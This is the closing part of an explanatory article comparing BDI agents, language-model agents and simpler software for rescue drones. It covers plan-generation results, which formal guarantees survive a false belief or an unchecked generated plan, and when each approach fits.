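| Claude 3.7 | 60% | 2.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 3.8 | 0 |
| Expert | 100% | 3.0 | 0 |

Gemini's plans were the most general and used the agent's existing goals and beliefs correctly, but they worked in only one of five runs. GPT-4.1's plans contained semantic errors but succeeded every time. An officer who approved plans by reading them could easily have chosen the wrong set, so generated plans also need simulation or model checking.

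These results come from 2025 models on a toy problem, and five runs are very few. A model whose plans work only 55% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all five runs (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

A model can also take many seconds to reply. Ciatto and colleagues recommend pausing only the intention that needs the new plan, so that the agent can keep responding to other events. For example, a drone could still react to a low battery while it waits.

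### Which guarantees survive

Suppose someone says "there's nobody left on the chemist's roof" and the language model wrongly adds the belief that a casualty is there. According to its proof, the drone will eventually report any casualty it believes exists, provided its link works when needed. The proof still holds, because the checker tried every combination of perceptions, true or false. The drone reports the casualty as required, and a boat crew goes to an empty roof.

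The opposite mistake, in which the model misses a real report, is worse. The proof doesn't help then, just as it doesn't help when the camera misses a person, so the model also needs its own tests.

The proof becomes almost meaningless if the model can add any belief. For example, if a commander says "got it, thanks" to somebody else, the model might add the belief "reported", which would make the property true although nobody has received the drone's report. The tablet's acknowledgement should therefore remain the only source of this belief, and only the relevant sensors should update beliefs about the battery and the link.

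An unchecked plan removes more of the guarantees. Suppose the drone has only its original three plans, none of which covers seeing a casualty when the link is down, and a language model generates the plan "hover until the link returns". The plan uses only permitted actions and seems sensible. But if the link never returns, the drone hovers until its battery runs out, and nobody learns about the casualty.

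| Guarantee | After a false belief | After an unchecked plan |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses only permitted actions | Survives | Survives if software rejects unknown actions |
| It reports every casualty it believes in | Survives under the proof's assumptions, but the casualty may not exist | Fails until someone checks the whole set of plans again |
| The crew has read every plan it may use | Survives | Fails |
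| The trace shows why it acted | Survives, but investigators also need the original message | Shows which plan it used, but not why the model wrote it |
| A separate monitor keeps it out of a landing area | Survives if the monitor has its own reliable position data | Survives on the same condition |

It is probably safest to generate new plans between flights. A language model could suggest plans for situations that the existing ones don't cover, a model checker could test the new set, and a fire officer could approve it. This would reduce the work of writing plans without letting the drone run an unchecked one. The drone would still have no plan for a completely new situation during a flight, so it would need a safe default, such as storing the location and returning.

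### Choosing an approach, or using neither

A BDI agent makes most sense when the agent must act quickly by itself, experts can describe the important situations in advance, and a wrong action could kill someone. A drone that has to balance the demands of its battery, its radio link and several casualties fits fairly well. Developers of a BDI agent can fix a dangerous combination of plans once and check that it stays fixed, whereas a change to a language model's instructions may not work every time.

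The best argument for a language-model agent is that disasters and illnesses often don't match plans written in advance. The drone that flew past a person on a roof followed every plan it had, so doing nothing in an unfamiliar case can also kill. A language-model agent might have recorded the person's location even though no one had written a rule for it. It is also much better suited to handling conversations and confused reports, particularly if a clinician or commander has time to check its suggestions before anyone acts on them.

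Many jobs need neither kind of agent. A hospital that wants to call a nurse whenever a patient's glucose falls below a set level needs only an alarm. A fixed rule in the flight controller can handle a drone that only has to fly home when it loses its link. A printed checklist may be enough when a person is present and has time to follow it. These tools are easier to test because they don't have several goals that can conflict.

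For more complicated jobs, ordinary software is still a serious alternative to BDI agents. *Evaluating BDI Agents in ROS* (2025) sets out experiments that compare BDI agents with equivalent Python programs on teams of robots. In one, a robot's navigation agent fails, and the system has to detect the failure and give that robot's tasks to the others. A fire service should ask for such a comparison before it pays for a BDI agent, since beating a language model doesn't show that the agent is better than a simpler program.

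A conventional planning program may be the best choice for a task that people can describe completely in formal terms, such as moving supplies between shelters with a fixed number of vehicles. Software can check whether the program's plan is valid, and some planning methods can prove that no plan exists. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests, language models rarely recognised when no plan existed.

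Even turning a request into a command may not need a language model. *System 1 agents* (2026) compares language-model agents with another kind, designed to run locally and quickly. The local agents made 10,888 calls to software tools without inventing a value. When a request lacked a required value, any value they filled in came from elsewhere in the request, which can still cause mistakes. For example, an agent asked to "send boats to 14 Mill Lane" might order 14 boats, so the dispatch software should check the number against the boats available.
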